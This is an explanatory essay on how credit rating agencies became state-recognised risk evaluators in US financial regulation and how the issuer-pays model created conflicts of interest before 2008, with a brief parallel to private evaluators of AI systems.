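# Credit rating agencies as state-recognized risk evaluators: their failure before 2008 and its lessons for AI evaluators

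## Bonds, credit ratings and mortgage securities

A credit rating agency is a private firm that grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's, Standard and Poor's (S&P, whose rating arm is now called S&P Global Ratings) and Fitch issued about 95% of outstanding ratings, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). John Moody began grading American railroad bonds in 1909, Fitch issued its first ratings in 1924, and a merger created Standard and Poor's in 1941.

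From 1975, the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave credit rating agencies a status that made their ratings count in financial rules. In the years before 2008, the agencies gave their highest grade to thousands of securities built from American home loans. They later downgraded many of these securities, often to grades that indicate a serious risk of nonpayment. The collapse of the market for these securities contributed to the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

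### Bonds and default

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can buy and sell. A company, city or national government that needs money can borrow from a bank or become an issuer by selling bonds directly to investors. Someone who pays $1,000 for a ten-year bond with 5% interest expects $50 a year for ten years and then the $1,000 back. Unlike shareholders, bondholders receive no more than this if the company does very well, so they worry mainly about the chance that it does badly. Riskier issuers have to offer higher interest to find buyers.

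Rating agencies define default, the failure to pay as agreed, more broadly than a missed payment. S&P Global Ratings (2025) also counts a bond as in default when the issuer files for bankruptcy, or when a struggling issuer restructures its debt on worse terms than it originally promised. Such a restructuring is often a distressed exchange, in which bondholders accept new bonds worth less than their old ones. Distressed exchanges made up 59.3% of the 145 corporate defaults in S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025).

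A bondholder's loss in a default can range from nothing to the whole investment. *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings* (Sheridan, 2026), an article for an Australian bond broker, gives the example of AxsessToday, which defaulted in late 2018. Investors with secured bonds, which had a claim on specific assets, got all their capital back, while those with unsecured bonds got about 34%. Analysts therefore calculate the expected loss by multiplying the probability of default by the share of the investment that would be lost. If both kinds of bond had a 10% chance of default, the expected loss would have been zero on the secured bonds and 6.6% (10% of 66%) on the unsecured ones.

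### The rating scale

S&P and Fitch ratings run from AAA down to D, which means default. Moody's labels the grades slightly differently, as Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on down to C. S&P and Fitch divide most grades further with plus and minus signs, and Moody's does so with the numbers 1 to 3. Each step on the resulting scale, such as from AA to AA-, is called a notch.

The most consequential notch is between BBB- and BB+ (Baa3 and Ba1 at Moody's). Bonds rated BBB- or higher are "investment grade", and those rated lower are "speculative grade", or "junk". S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) traces the term "investment grade" to bonds that bank regulators and market participants considered suitable for financial institutions to own. Many large investors still set a minimum grade for what they will hold, so an issuer downgraded by one notch across this line can lose a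 whole class of buyers even if its finances have barely changed.

The table shows S&P's description of each grade and, according to the default study, the average default record of the companies that held it between 1981 and 2024.

| Grade | Capacity to pay, in S&P's view | In default within one year | In default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | Extremely strong | 0.00% | 0.34% |
| AA | Very strong | 0.02% | 0.28% |
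| A | Strong, somewhat exposed to a bad economy | 0.05% | 0.39% |
| BBB | Adequate, more exposed to a bad economy | 0.14% | 1.36% |
| BB | Sufficient for now, with major uncertainties | 0.56% | 5.75% |
| B | Sufficient for now, likely to weaken in bad conditions | 2.93% | 15.60% |
| CCC to C | Vulnerable already, or close to default | 26.12% | 46.53% |

Corporate credit ratings have separated good risks from bad ones quite well over four decades. The five-year default rates in the top two lines are out of order, but defaults at that level are so rare that a few cases can reverse the order.

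### What a rating claims

Officially, an AAA rating means "safer than AA", not "about one chance in three hundred of default over five years". S&P Global Ratings (2009) describes its ratings as primarily relative rankings and denies that they measure absolute default probability. Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023) likewise calls its ratings ordinal, meaning that they give an order and no quantities. Moody's reasons that default rates rise and fall with the economy, so an agency that tied each letter to a fixed rate would have to regrade much of the market in every downturn and then reverse the changes. In S&P's figures, the default rate among B-rated companies rose from 0.25% in 2007 to 10.87% in 2009.

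S&P judges its own performance on the same basis. Its main score, the Gini ratio, compares the ratings' ranking of companies with a perfect ranking, in which every company that defaulted ranked below every company that did not. Over one-year periods, the ratings have averaged about 83%, where 100% is a perfect ranking. If the default rate in every grade doubled, the score would hardly change, because the ranking would be the same.

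However, the agencies' own documents don't fully support the view that ratings are purely relative. S&P's 2009 statement also ties each grade to a level of economic stress that a borrower should be able to survive. S&P wants a given letter to mean roughly the same thing for a Canadian mining company and a British mortgage-backed security. (The statement was published after the mortgage downgrades, so it is poor evidence of what investors heard beforehand.) Moody's acknowledges that some of its models require absolute numbers. It takes them from a table of "idealized" default rates that its staff built in 1989 from four historical data points, setting the rates for the top grades below the historical ones. As of 2023, Moody's had never revised the table. For securities backed by pools of loans, analysts can first estimate the expected loss and then derive the letter from it using the table,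 although the committee that decides the rating may depart from the model.

Equivalent grades also mean slightly different things at different agencies. S&P puts most weight on the likelihood of default, while Moody's ratings also reflect how much investors would lose. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a guide for the public by the regulator's staff, warns that no agreed method exists for measuring the accuracy of ratings. It also notes that corporate bonds have historically defaulted more often than municipal bonds with the same grade.

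Investors have a practical reason to read ratings such as AAA as measures of absolute risk, whatever the agencies' definitions say. To decide what to pay for a bond, or how much to set aside against losses, they need to know roughly how many such bonds will fail, and they cannot work that out from a ranking alone. Reading ratings this way works tolerably well as long as future defaults resemble past ones. A rating also leaves out other things buyers need to know, including whether the price is fair and whether anyone will want the bond when it is time to sell.

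### Why buyers and regulators rely on someone else's opinion

A pension fund may own bonds from several hundred issuers. To judge each one properly, its staff would have to read the accounts, question the managers and monitor the issuer for years, which for most holdings would cost more than it could save. Issuers know their own prospects far better than investors do, a gap economists call information asymmetry. They also have every reason to describe those prospects favorably. According to the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, rating agencies are founded on the premise that they help investors with this problem by offering an expert and neutral assessment.

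A rating agency can assess a bond once for all investors. It may also learn more than an outsider could, since issuers that request a rating often share unpublished information with its analysts. Issuers benefit too, because a good grade from a trusted third party lets them borrow more cheaply from investors who know nothing else about them. These benefits depend on trust in the agency, and in principle investors would soon ignore its grades if its AAA bonds kept defaulting.

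Regulators face a problem similar to the pension fund's. Banks, insurers and brokers can harm their customers by failing, so regulators require them to hold capital, a cushion of their own money that absorbs losses, and to hold more of it against riskier assets. Regulators therefore need a way to judge which assets are riskier. They could grade every bond themselves, but that would take a large staff and expose them to pressure from every issuer. They could let each firm grade its own holdings, but firms would have an incentive to understate the risk so they could hold less capital. They could also use the ratings that investors already use. The SEC did this in 1975, when it began to use ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" (NRSROs) in setting brokers' capital requirements.

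When regulators use a credit rating in their rules, they also change its effect. An investor who distrusts the rating can ignore it, but a broker whose capital requirement depends on it cannot. An issuer that hopes to sell to the broker therefore has a reason to want the rating even if nobody believes it.

### Turning home loans into securities

Securitization is the process of pooling loans and selling investors claims on the borrowers' payments. Suppose a mortgage lender, the originator, makes ten thirty-year home loans of $100,000 each at 6% interest. An arranger, typically an investment bank, sets up a special purpose entity, a company that exists only to hold these loans. The entity sells $1 million of securities to investors such as pension funds, insurers and banks, and uses their money to buy the loans from the originator. The originator can then lend the $1 million again without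 waiting thirty years for repayment, and the investors bear the losses if the homeowners stop paying.

The arranger usually cuts the pool into tranches, slices that bear losses in a fixed order, rather than giving every investor an equal share. Suppose there is a senior tranche of $800,000, a junior tranche of $150,000 and an equity tranche of $50,000. Senior investors are paid first and accept 5% interest, or $40,000 a year. Junior investors are paid next and want 8%, or $12,000. Equity investors are paid last and get whatever remains. The ten loans bring in $60,000 a year, so, ignoring fees, the equity investors get $8,000, a return of 16%.

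Now suppose some homeowners default, and that each default costs the pool $40,000 after the sale of the house.

| Defaults among the ten loans | Loss to the pool | Equity investors lose | Junior investors lose | Senior investors lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $120,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| 6 | $240,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $40,000 |

Senior investors lose nothing until the sixth default, because 20% of the money in the pool absorbs losses before theirs does. A pool of mediocre loans can therefore yield a large slice with a very high rating, even though the loans themselves are no safer. How safe the senior investors are depends on whether homeowners get into trouble separately or all together, as happens when house prices fall everywhere.

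Real pools hold hundreds or thousands of loans, so the buyer of a tranche is even less able to inspect them than to inspect a company. A company usually exists before anyone rates its bonds, but an arranger can consult an agency's published criteria while still deciding how to divide the pool into tranches. The Congressional Research Service notes that many observers saw investment-grade ratings as critical to building these securities.

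A security backed by a pool of home loans, like the ones in the example, is a residential mortgage-backed security, or RMBS. Sales of private mortgage-backed securities grew from $126 billion in 2000 to $1.145 trillion in 2006, according to the same briefing. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is backed by a pool of tranches of other securities, often RMBS, and the arranger cuts that pool into tranches again.

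The second cut can produce new senior tranches out of old junior ones. A CDO might hold the junior tranches of ten pools like the one above, $1.5 million in all. If three homeowners default in every pool, the senior RMBS investors still lose nothing, but the CDO loses $700,000. If its arranger cut it in the same proportions as the original pools, its senior investors bear $400,000 of that loss, a third of their investment.

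### Recognition, payment and choice

Much of the dispute over what went wrong with these ratings concerns who recognizes an evaluator, who pays it and who chooses it. For a restaurant inspector, the local government usually does all three. For mortgage securities before 2008, the SEC recognized the agencies, but the issuers and arrangers who wanted high grades paid for the ratings and chose which agencies to hire. Some agencies instead charge the investors who use their ratings, though the SEC's staff point out that investors can also prefer a higher or lower grade, depending on what they own. The same questions matter again in 2026 because governments have begun to recognize private evaluators of artificial intelligence, including independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or their developers. Officials who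 cannot easily inspect an AI system themselves have the same reason to rely on an outside opinion as the SEC had in 1975, and they too must decide whether the company being assessed may pay for that opinion and choose who gives it.

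## How US law came to rely on private ratings, 1931–2006

American bank examiners used bond ratings informally before any rule depended on them. In 1930 Gustav Osterhus of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York devised a way to combine the ratings of a bank's bonds into a single number, the "desirability weighting" of its portfolio. Over the next 75 years, hundreds of laws and regulations came to include conditions based on ratings. Most of the steps were small, and each solved an immediate problem for a regulator.

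### The bank rules of the 1930s

The first formal rule came in September 1931 from the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises national banks. According to the law professor Frank Partnoy's *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), banks could keep bonds rated BBB or higher on their books at the price they had paid, but had to write off part of the value of anything rated lower. Bond prices had fallen a long way by then, so ratings made a real difference to how healthy a bank looked. A bank that had paid $1,000 for a bond now trading at $700 could still report $1,000 if the bond was rated BBB, but had to report some of the loss if it was rated BB. Banking superintendents in New York, Ohio and several other states adopted the same plan.

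In February 1936 the Comptroller went further and banned national banks from buying bonds that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative". A note to the ruling referred banks to "recognized rating manuals" for the meaning of this phrase. In doubtful cases, a bond needed the support of at least two manuals. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bond issues did not qualify.

Bankers protested loudly. Some argued that the ruling favored large companies over sound ones and would lull banks into trusting grades that described only the past. The Missouri Bankers Association objected that giving private agencies the power to decide what counted as a sound investment was unprecedented and not justified by their record. That May the Comptroller, J.F.T. O'Connor, assured bankers in California that his office did not intend to delegate this responsibility, which still lay with each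 bank's directors. He may have been right legally, but a bond dealer could now almost never sell a bank anything rated below BBB, regardless of what the bank's directors thought of it.

The ruling also led the agencies to rate bonds before they were issued, not just afterward. Issuers wanted the rating in advance because it now determined whether banks could buy the bonds. But the Comptroller had never listed which manuals counted as "recognized", so the ruling did not reserve the business for particular firms. For this reason, Partnoy considers the 1930s rules much less harmful than what followed in the 1970s.

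### Insurance regulators

State insurance regulators also came to rely on the agencies' letter grades. They had published official values for insurers' securities through the NAIC since 1908. By the late 1990s, the NAIC's valuation office sorted bonds into six classes that followed the agencies' grades, each with its own capital charge. The table shows the charges Partnoy reports, applied to $100 million of bonds.

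| Rating | NAIC class | Capital the insurer had to set aside |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to A- | 1 | $0.3 million |
| BBB+ to BBB- | 2 | $1 million |
| BB+ to BB- | 3 | $2 million |
| B+ to B- | 4 | $4.5 million |
| CCC+ to C- | 5 | $10 million |
| D | 6 | $30 million |

The charges roughly tracked risk and rose in steps. An insurer that bought a BB+ bond instead of a BBB- bond had to hold twice as much capital, but it could still buy the bond. Under the bank ruling of 1936, the same one-notch difference could bar a bank from buying it.

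### The net capital rule of 1975

A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities both for customers and for itself. Dozens of them failed between 1968 and 1970, putting their customers' money at risk, and the SEC decided to write one capital rule for the whole industry. Its first full draft, in late 1972, did not mention ratings. But the New York Stock Exchange already used ratings in the capital rule for its own members, and trade bodies and law firms urged the SEC to copy it.

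Some of the SEC's staff preferred to rely on market prices, and they had a recent reason to distrust ratings. The Penn Central railroad's short-term debt had been rated "prime" until about three weeks before the railroad went bankrupt in 1970, and SEC investigators had sharply criticized the rating firm. The SEC nevertheless wrote ratings into its next draft of the rule, in November 1973, and adopted the rule in June 1975. In the final version, a bond needed two ratings instead of one.

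The net capital rule, Rule 15c3-1, is meant to ensure that a failing broker-dealer can pay its customers and close down in an orderly way. The firm starts with its net worth and subtracts assets it could not sell quickly, such as buildings. It then subtracts a percentage, known as a haircut, of the market value of each security it owns, in case prices fall before it can sell. The remainder is its net capital, which must stay above a minimum. The SEC (2014) later explained that highly rated securities got smaller haircuts because it considered their prices less volatile.

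Suppose a broker-dealer owns $100 million of ordinary corporate bonds that mature in five to ten years. The bonds come from enough issuers to avoid the rule's extra charge for concentrated holdings. The firm owns nothing else that needs a deduction, and its minimum net capital is $5 million. The table uses the percentages in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), one of the last editions before the SEC removed ratings from the rule.

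| The bonds | Haircut | Deduction | Net worth the firm needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top four grades (BBB- or higher) at two NRSROs | 7% | $7 million | $12 million |
| Without two such ratings, but easy to sell | 15% | $15 million | $20 million |
| Without a ready market | 100% | $100 million | $105 million |

The two ratings therefore free $8 million of the firm's capital. Suppose its shareholders expect 15% a year on their money, while the firm can borrow at 5%. Replacing $8 million of borrowed money with shareholders' money then costs an extra $800,000 a year, or 0.8% of the value of the bonds. The firm should accept a yield up to 0.8 percentage points lower on bonds with the two ratings, even if it thinks the agencies' analysts know nothing. (The 15% and 5% are made up, but some saving exists whenever shareholders expect more than lenders do.)

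The last row of the table could also apply to bonds below investment grade, since many rarely traded. An SEC (1994) staff letter let broker-dealers treat some of these bonds as having a ready market, which moved them from the third row to the second.

The size of the saving depended on the bond's maturity. Bonds due within a year had a haircut of 2% with the ratings and 15% without them, while for bonds with 25 years or more to run the figures were 9% and 15%. A AAA bond and a BBB- bond of the same maturity had the same haircut, so the entire regulatory benefit came from being rated investment grade. Haircuts on municipal bonds depended only on maturity, so the SEC could evidently write a schedule without ratings, at least for a class of bonds that rarely defaulted.

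### Recognition by staff letter

The SEC's 1975 rule counted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" (NRSROs), because otherwise someone could have started an agency that rated every bond AAA. But the rule did not define the term, as the SEC acknowledged when it reviewed the subject in 1994.

The SEC's staff used no-action letters in place of a definition. In such a letter, the staff tell a firm that they will not recommend enforcement action if it does a particular thing. The SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005) traces the practice to 1975, when the staff decided to raise no questions about broker-dealers that used ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch. The status that later mattered so much to the agencies began as reassurance for users of their ratings. One early letter, from November 1975, went to the treasurer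 of Coughlin & Co., which was not a rating agency.

Over the next thirty years, the staff recognized only six more agencies:

- Duff and Phelps (1982)
- McCarthy, Crisanti & Maffei (1983)
- IBCA (1990)
- Thomson BankWatch (1991)
- Dominion Bond Rating Service, or DBRS (2003)
- A.M. Best (2005)

Mergers and takeovers absorbed the first four. The economist Lawrence White told the Senate banking committee that the only NRSROs at the end of 2000 were Moody's, S&P and Fitch, the same three as in 1975. White argues that the category had become a barrier to entry.

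One reason was the staff's main criterion, which required an applicant to show that the main users of ratings in the United States already regarded its ratings as credible and reliable. Those users had less reason to pay attention to an agency whose ratings did not count in their capital calculations, so a new agency had trouble building the reputation it needed to gain recognition. The staff also considered an agency's finances, the size and quality of its workforce, its procedures and its independence from the companies it rated. These are sensible things to check, but the staff had no formal mechanism for checking them again once an agency was recognized.

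The SEC knew about these problems long before it fixed them. In 1997 it proposed a definition of an NRSRO and an application process, but it never adopted them. When it examined the NRSROs after opening an investigation in 2002, it had trouble getting their records. The agencies argued that the record-keeping rules for investment advisers did not cover the rating business, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech allowed them to withhold some documents. By then regulators had relied on ratings for more than a quarter of a century, with little clear power to inspect how the agencies produced them.

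### How the term spread

The SEC (1997) observed that use of the NRSRO concept had by then expanded well beyond its original purpose in the net capital rule. Other rule-writers also needed a simple test of credit quality, and they could copy the phrase "rated investment grade by an NRSRO." Many new rules gave "NRSRO" the same meaning as in the net capital rule, which did not define it.

In 1984, Congress passed a law meant to widen the market for mortgage securities. To qualify as a "mortgage related security", a security needed a rating in one of the top two categories from at least one NRSRO. The SEC let issuers of investment-grade bonds and asset-backed securities register their offerings on a shorter form. The Department of Education used NRSRO ratings to judge whether colleges were financially sound enough to take part in federal student aid. California's insurance code used NRSRO ratings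 to limit what insurers could buy, and Canadian securities regulators adopted the term as well. Claire Hill's *Regulating the Rating Agencies* (2005) includes trust companies and pension funds among the many investors that regulation required or encouraged to buy investment-grade securities. When Partnoy searched legal databases in the late 1990s, he found more than 1,000 references to NRSROs in securities regulation alone.

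The term also appeared in private contracts. For instance, two firms that trade derivatives may agree that each will post more collateral if its rating falls. A downgrade can then drain a company's cash just as investors are becoming nervous about it.

Recognition also brought legal protection. Under US securities law, accountants who consent to having their work cited in an issuer's offering documents can be liable as experts if that work is misleading. An SEC rule exempted NRSROs from this liability.

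Money market funds show most clearly what such a rule could do to a market. These funds hold very short-term debt, including commercial paper, which companies issue to borrow for a few weeks or months. After several defaults on commercial paper, the SEC proposed in July 1990 limiting each fund to 5% of its assets in "second-tier" paper, which had the agencies' second-highest short-term grade. The limit took effect in June 1991. Partnoy relies on a study by Leland Crabbe and Mitchell Post of the Federal Reserve, who tracked the funds' holdings.

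| Period | Second-tier paper held by money funds | Share of fund assets |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 1989 | $24.7 billion | 8.22% |
| First half of 1990 | $13.8 billion | 4.24% |
| December 1990 | $6.0 billion | 1.30% |
| June 1991 | $1.4 billion | 0.40% |
| December 1991 | $23 million | 0.01% |

Between June 1990 and February 1991, the extra yield that second-tier issuers paid over first-tier issuers rose from 0.21 to 0.47 percentage points. Crabbe and Post concluded that the new limits had significantly reduced the supply of credit to second-tier issuers.

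But the rule probably explains only part of the collapse. About half of the fall in the funds' holdings came before the SEC proposed the rule, presumably because the defaults had frightened fund managers. The funds also ended up holding far less than the 5% they were still allowed. Crabbe and Post mention the recession and the defaults as other possible causes of the wider yield gap, and fear of bad publicity may also have kept funds away. Even so, the law now limited how much of a second-tier company's debt its best customers could hold, and a rating one grade higher would remove that limit.

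Once so many rules used ratings, regulators found them hard to give up. The political scientist Andreas Kruck (2017) argues in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* that a regulator that relies on a private body for long enough tends not to build the expertise to replace it, and that everyone involved comes to see the arrangement as normal. He expects the problem to be worst where the private body was already powerful, where the regulator delegated a lot of authority, and where the arrangement has lasted a long time. The rating agencies meet all three conditions. In 2003 the SEC asked the public whether it should keep using ratings in its rules. Of the 46 responses, only four favored abolishing the NRSRO concept, and many of the others warned that abolition would be disruptive and expensive.

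### The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006

Congress replaced the staff letters with a formal system in September 2006. Under the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act, an agency with at least three years in the business could apply to the SEC to register as an NRSRO. The SEC then had 90 days to register it or begin proceedings to refuse. Most applicants had to include statements from at least ten large institutional investors that had used their ratings for the previous three years. This requirement kept part of the old test of market acceptance, but applicants now knew how much acceptance they needed. By mid-2008, nine agencies had registered, according to the SEC.

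Registered agencies also had to disclose their methods and the past performance of their ratings, manage conflicts of interest, protect issuers' confidential information and appoint a compliance officer. The Act required the SEC to prohibit certain abuses of market power, such as threatening an issuer with a lower rating unless it bought other services. The SEC gained the power to inspect the agencies' records and to suspend or revoke a registration.

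However, the Act barred the SEC and the states from regulating the substance of ratings or the procedures and methodologies agencies used to produce them. The SEC could check whether an agency followed its published method, but it could not require a better one. This limit was reasonable in that a regulator that approves rating methods comes close to issuing ratings itself, a role the SEC had resisted before. In 1976 one of its commissioners opposed a plan to let cities appeal their ratings to the SEC, because it would have drawn the SEC into judging which cities might default. Still, the limit left the government in the odd position of requiring financial firms to act on ratings and deciding whose ratings counted, without the legal power to require that the ratings be good.

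The SEC issued its first rules under the Act in June 2007. By then the agencies had rated most of the mortgage securities that would soon fail. The Act also left in place all the rules that gave ratings their legal force. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) calls the Act's reforms "modest".

### Reputation or regulatory license

In the 1980s and 1990s, most legal scholars who wrote about the agencies argued that issuers paid for ratings because investors trusted an agency with a record of being right. In their account, an agency takes years to build this "reputational capital" and would put it at risk for a single fee if it sold a flattering grade. The market therefore disciplines the agencies, and regulators who use ratings are only relying on something that investors already trust.

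Partnoy proposed a different explanation in 1999. Once a rule rewards people for holding highly rated bonds, an agency sells both its opinion and the right to more lenient treatment under the rule. He called this right a "regulatory license". The license keeps its value even if the opinion is worthless, as long as the regulator continues to accept the agency's ratings.

He illustrates the idea with a company that certifies meat. At first, buyers pay attention to its certificates only because they are accurate. If it passes bad meat, buyers stop trusting it and the company loses its income. Then the Department of Agriculture decides that shoppers may buy only Grade A meat, and that only a few approved companies may award the grade. Sellers now need a certificate whether or not anyone believes it. The approved companies can charge more because new competitors cannot easily enter. They can also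 start passing meat with fat and filler in it. They are now limited mainly by the chance that the department will withdraw its approval, and it may not notice the filler. A certifier lowers its standards until the profit from lowering them a little further no longer exceeds the loss from damage to its reputation, and the license reduces that loss.

Partnoy's main evidence is timing. Ratings became more important in the 1930s and again from the mid-1970s. Both times, regulators had begun to write ratings into rules, and the agencies had recently missed serious trouble. Between about 1940 and 1973, when regulators added few such rules, the importance of ratings barely changed. In Europe, where few rules used ratings, many companies did without them, and in 1989 S&P rated only 35 British corporations. Partnoy also quotes a Moody's executive, Thomas McGuire, who warned in 1995 that insurers were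 happy to buy junk bonds with inflated grades because the grades cut their capital charges. McGuire reasoned that an agency supplying such grades had no credibility to lose "because there is no one to be misled". His warning carries some weight because his own employer profited from the rules.

The argument from timing is weaker than it looks, because both theories predict what happened. The 1930s and the 1970s were also periods of alarming defaults, when investors had good reason to want more information about risk. Hill, also a law professor, attributes the growing demand for ratings in the 1970s to Penn Central and other large defaults.

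Hill's article is a measured defense of the agencies. She wrote it after the energy company Enron went bankrupt. The major agencies had rated Enron's debt investment grade until four days before the bankruptcy. She concedes that they did badly there but thinks they normally do "a good, if not stellar, job". S&P's long-run default rates support her, because they climb steeply from AAA to CCC, and grades with no information in them could not produce that pattern. Partnoy replies that the agencies often downgrade a company only after the market has noticed its trouble, which makes their record look more like foresight than it is. That may explain some of the gap in default rates at the bottom of the scale, where a CCC rating often follows bad news, but it seems unlikely to explain much of the difference between AAA and BB over five years.

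Hill thought the real problem was the lack of competition, which probably made ratings more expensive and somewhat worse than they could have been. She recommended that the SEC recognize more agencies, including provisional ones and specialists in one industry or region, and that it reconsider after several years whether to certify agencies at all. But she worried that conflicts of interest might become significant with many more agencies in the market.

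### What happened when the SEC recognized DBRS

Both theories can be true, since a rating can inform investors and also bring better treatment under a rule. To measure the second effect separately, researchers need a case in which a rating's legal status changes but the information in it does not. This happened on February 24, 2003, when the SEC's staff recognized DBRS, a Canadian agency that already rated many companies with bonds in the US market. Its existing ratings then counted under rules that required a recognized agency's rating.

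The finance economists Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan used this event in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010). They compared each firm's DBRS rating with its ratings from the agencies the SEC already recognized, then looked at how its bond yields changed after the SEC recognized DBRS. Investors could already take DBRS ratings into account before recognition, so if they cared only about information, firms that DBRS rated higher than its rivals did should have seen no particular change. If legal status mattered, those firms should have been able to borrow more cheaply.

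After DBRS was recognized, a firm's bond yields fell by 39 basis points (0.39 percentage points) for each notch by which its DBRS rating was better than its other ratings. On $100 million of debt, that is $390,000 a year.

The effect came mainly from firms whose DBRS rating was better than their others, and it was larger for bonds near the boundary between investment grade and junk. Both results make sense if rules were the cause. For example, a bond might have a BBB- from one recognized agency, a BB+ from another and a BBB- from DBRS. Before DBRS was recognized in February 2003, that bond had only one investment-grade rating that counted under the net capital rule. Afterwards it had two, and a broker-dealer's haircut on it would have dropped from 15% to 7%. A lower rating from DBRS did not raise the haircut on a bond that already had two investment-grade ratings, and recognition changed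 nothing for a bond with three AA ratings.

Investors may also have taken the recognition as a sign of quality. The SEC's staff had just examined DBRS and approved it, so investors who knew little about the agency might reasonably have trusted its ratings more. That could explain part of the fall in yields, but it explains less well why the effect was larger around the boundary that mattered most to regulators.

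The study therefore supports the central part of Partnoy's theory, that official recognition itself makes a rating valuable, and estimates how much that recognition is worth. It does not test his further claim that ratings had lost most of their value as information, because its comparison holds the information constant. For corporate bonds, the default records are evidence against that claim.

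## From investors paying to issuers paying, 1968–2001

Rules had made a good rating valuable to issuers since the 1930s, but for another thirty years the agencies got most of their income from investors. John Moody sold his first ratings in a book. According to White's *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (2013), Moody and the rivals who followed him were all publishers who already sold business information to investors, so it was natural for them to sell ratings the same way.

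Investors seem to have learned something from these books. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) studies the railroad ratings of 1909, which had no regulatory force and drew largely on public information. When Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors demanded a higher yield on it.

The subscription business was vulnerable because a rating is only a few letters long, and a subscriber can pass it on for free. Suppose an agency spends $10,000 a year analyzing a company, and the rating is worth $50 to each of 1,000 investors. The work is worth $50,000 in total, so it ought to be done. But if 900 of the investors get the rating from a friend, becoming what economists call free riders, the agency collects only $5,000 and loses money.

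### Why the agencies began to charge issuers

S&P began charging cities and other municipal issuers for ratings in 1968. Moody's began charging companies in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. White says nobody has thoroughly explored why, but there are four main possible reasons.

The best-known explanation is the photocopier. High-speed copying spread in the late 1960s, and investors could then reproduce a rating manual for very little. White called this the likely major cause in an earlier article for the magazine *Regulation* (2002). News reports from the time also indicate that the agencies felt they could not raise enough money from investors. Still, copying did not make subscriptions impossible. Smith and Walter's *Rating Agencies* (2001) reports that A.M. Best and the credit-scoring firm KMV were still selling ratings by subscription in 2001, and mentions technical and legal ways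 to limit the damage from copying.

The work was also becoming more expensive. *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* (Bush, 2022) reports the industry's view that subscriptions could not pay for enough skilled staff as markets grew larger and more complicated. Moody's never employed more than four people between 1920 and 1935. By 1995 it had 560 analysts, and S&P had 800. But most of that growth came after issuers began paying, so it may be as much a result of the new fees as a reason for them.

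The Penn Central railroad's default in 1970 made companies more willing to pay for ratings. Few large American companies had defaulted in the decades before, and investors suddenly wanted reassurance about borrowers they had taken for granted. The default could easily have made investors stop trusting ratings instead, because Penn Central's own "prime" rating had failed. The SEC's investigators found that the rating firm's staff had known by 1969 that the railroad might go bankrupt. S&P had started charging municipal issuers two years before the default, so the default was not the reason for that change.

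Regulation is the remaining possible explanation. White suggests that the agencies noticed how badly issuers needed ratings to sell bonds to banks and insurers. This explains why issuers would pay, but not the timing. The main bank rule dated from 1936, and the SEC adopted its net capital rule in 1975, after both agencies had switched.

The most plausible account combines these explanations. Copying and rising costs pushed the agencies to seek new revenue, while Penn Central and the existing rules made issuers willing to pay. Issuers also had far more at stake than any single subscriber. When investors still paid for ratings, Time magazine reported that a one-grade difference could change a borrower's interest rate by as much as half a percentage point. On a $20 million bond issue, that is $100,000 a year.

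### The conflict of interest and the reputation defense

An issuer that pays for its rating can threaten to take its business to a more generous agency. The agency can in turn threaten to publish an unflattering rating the issuer never requested. People saw the first problem immediately. In 1968 a *New York Times* reporter asked Brenton Harries, a vice president of S&P, whether the new fees might create a conflict of interest, and Harries said they would not.

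For the next thirty years, the agencies' defenders had a better argument, that no single issuer was worth the risk to an agency's reputation. In February 2001, Smith and Walter, finance professors at New York University, accepted that the conflict of interest was unavoidable but argued that the gain from a flattering rating was "totally out of proportion" to the damage it could do to the agency.

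Their figures for Moody's show why this was persuasive. Moody's earned about $500 million from ratings in 1999 and rated the debt of about 5,000 corporate issuers. Even if all the money had come from these issuers, the average one would have paid only $100,000 a year. When Moody's shares began trading separately in 2000, the market valued the company at about $4 billion. Suppose a flattering rating would keep an average issuer as a client for ten years, bringing in $1 million. Suppose also that getting caught would reduce the company's value by 1%, or $40 million. Ignoring the cost of doing the ratings, Moody's should refuse to give the flattering rating if the chance of getting caught is more than one in forty.

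The result depends on the size of the client. A client that paid $10 million a year would bring in $100 million over the same ten years, and keeping it would be worth the $40 million loss even if Moody's were certain to be caught. (The 1% is made up. A larger scandal could cost much more, and Smith and Walter thought it might even be fatal.)

The defense also requires that someone can tell when an agency's ratings are wrong. This is fairly easy with corporate bonds, because companies default every year and several agencies often rate the same bond, so investors can compare their records. It would be much harder with a new kind of security that had never been through a recession, and the agency might collect years of fees before its errors appeared.

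The agency must also expect to need investors' trust again, and investors must be free to act on their distrust. If a rule obliges them to use an agency's ratings, the agency can lose their trust without losing much business. Partnoy's term "regulatory license" describes this gap in the defense. Smith and Walter thought the two leading agencies' 80% share of the market made the defense safer, since neither needed to chase business, but that share also leaves few alternatives for a client who is disappointed with both.

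Ordinary corporate bonds met most of these conditions. The agencies also had internal safeguards, such as fixed fee schedules and committees that decided ratings jointly. White found no noticeable incidents of an agency giving in to an issuer in the 1980s and 1990s, and he cites studies suggesting that, if anything, rating standards became stricter from the 1970s onwards. The agencies had a reputation for toughness. In 1996 the journalist Thomas Friedman said the world had two superpowers, the United States and Moody's, and that it wasn't always clear which was more powerful.

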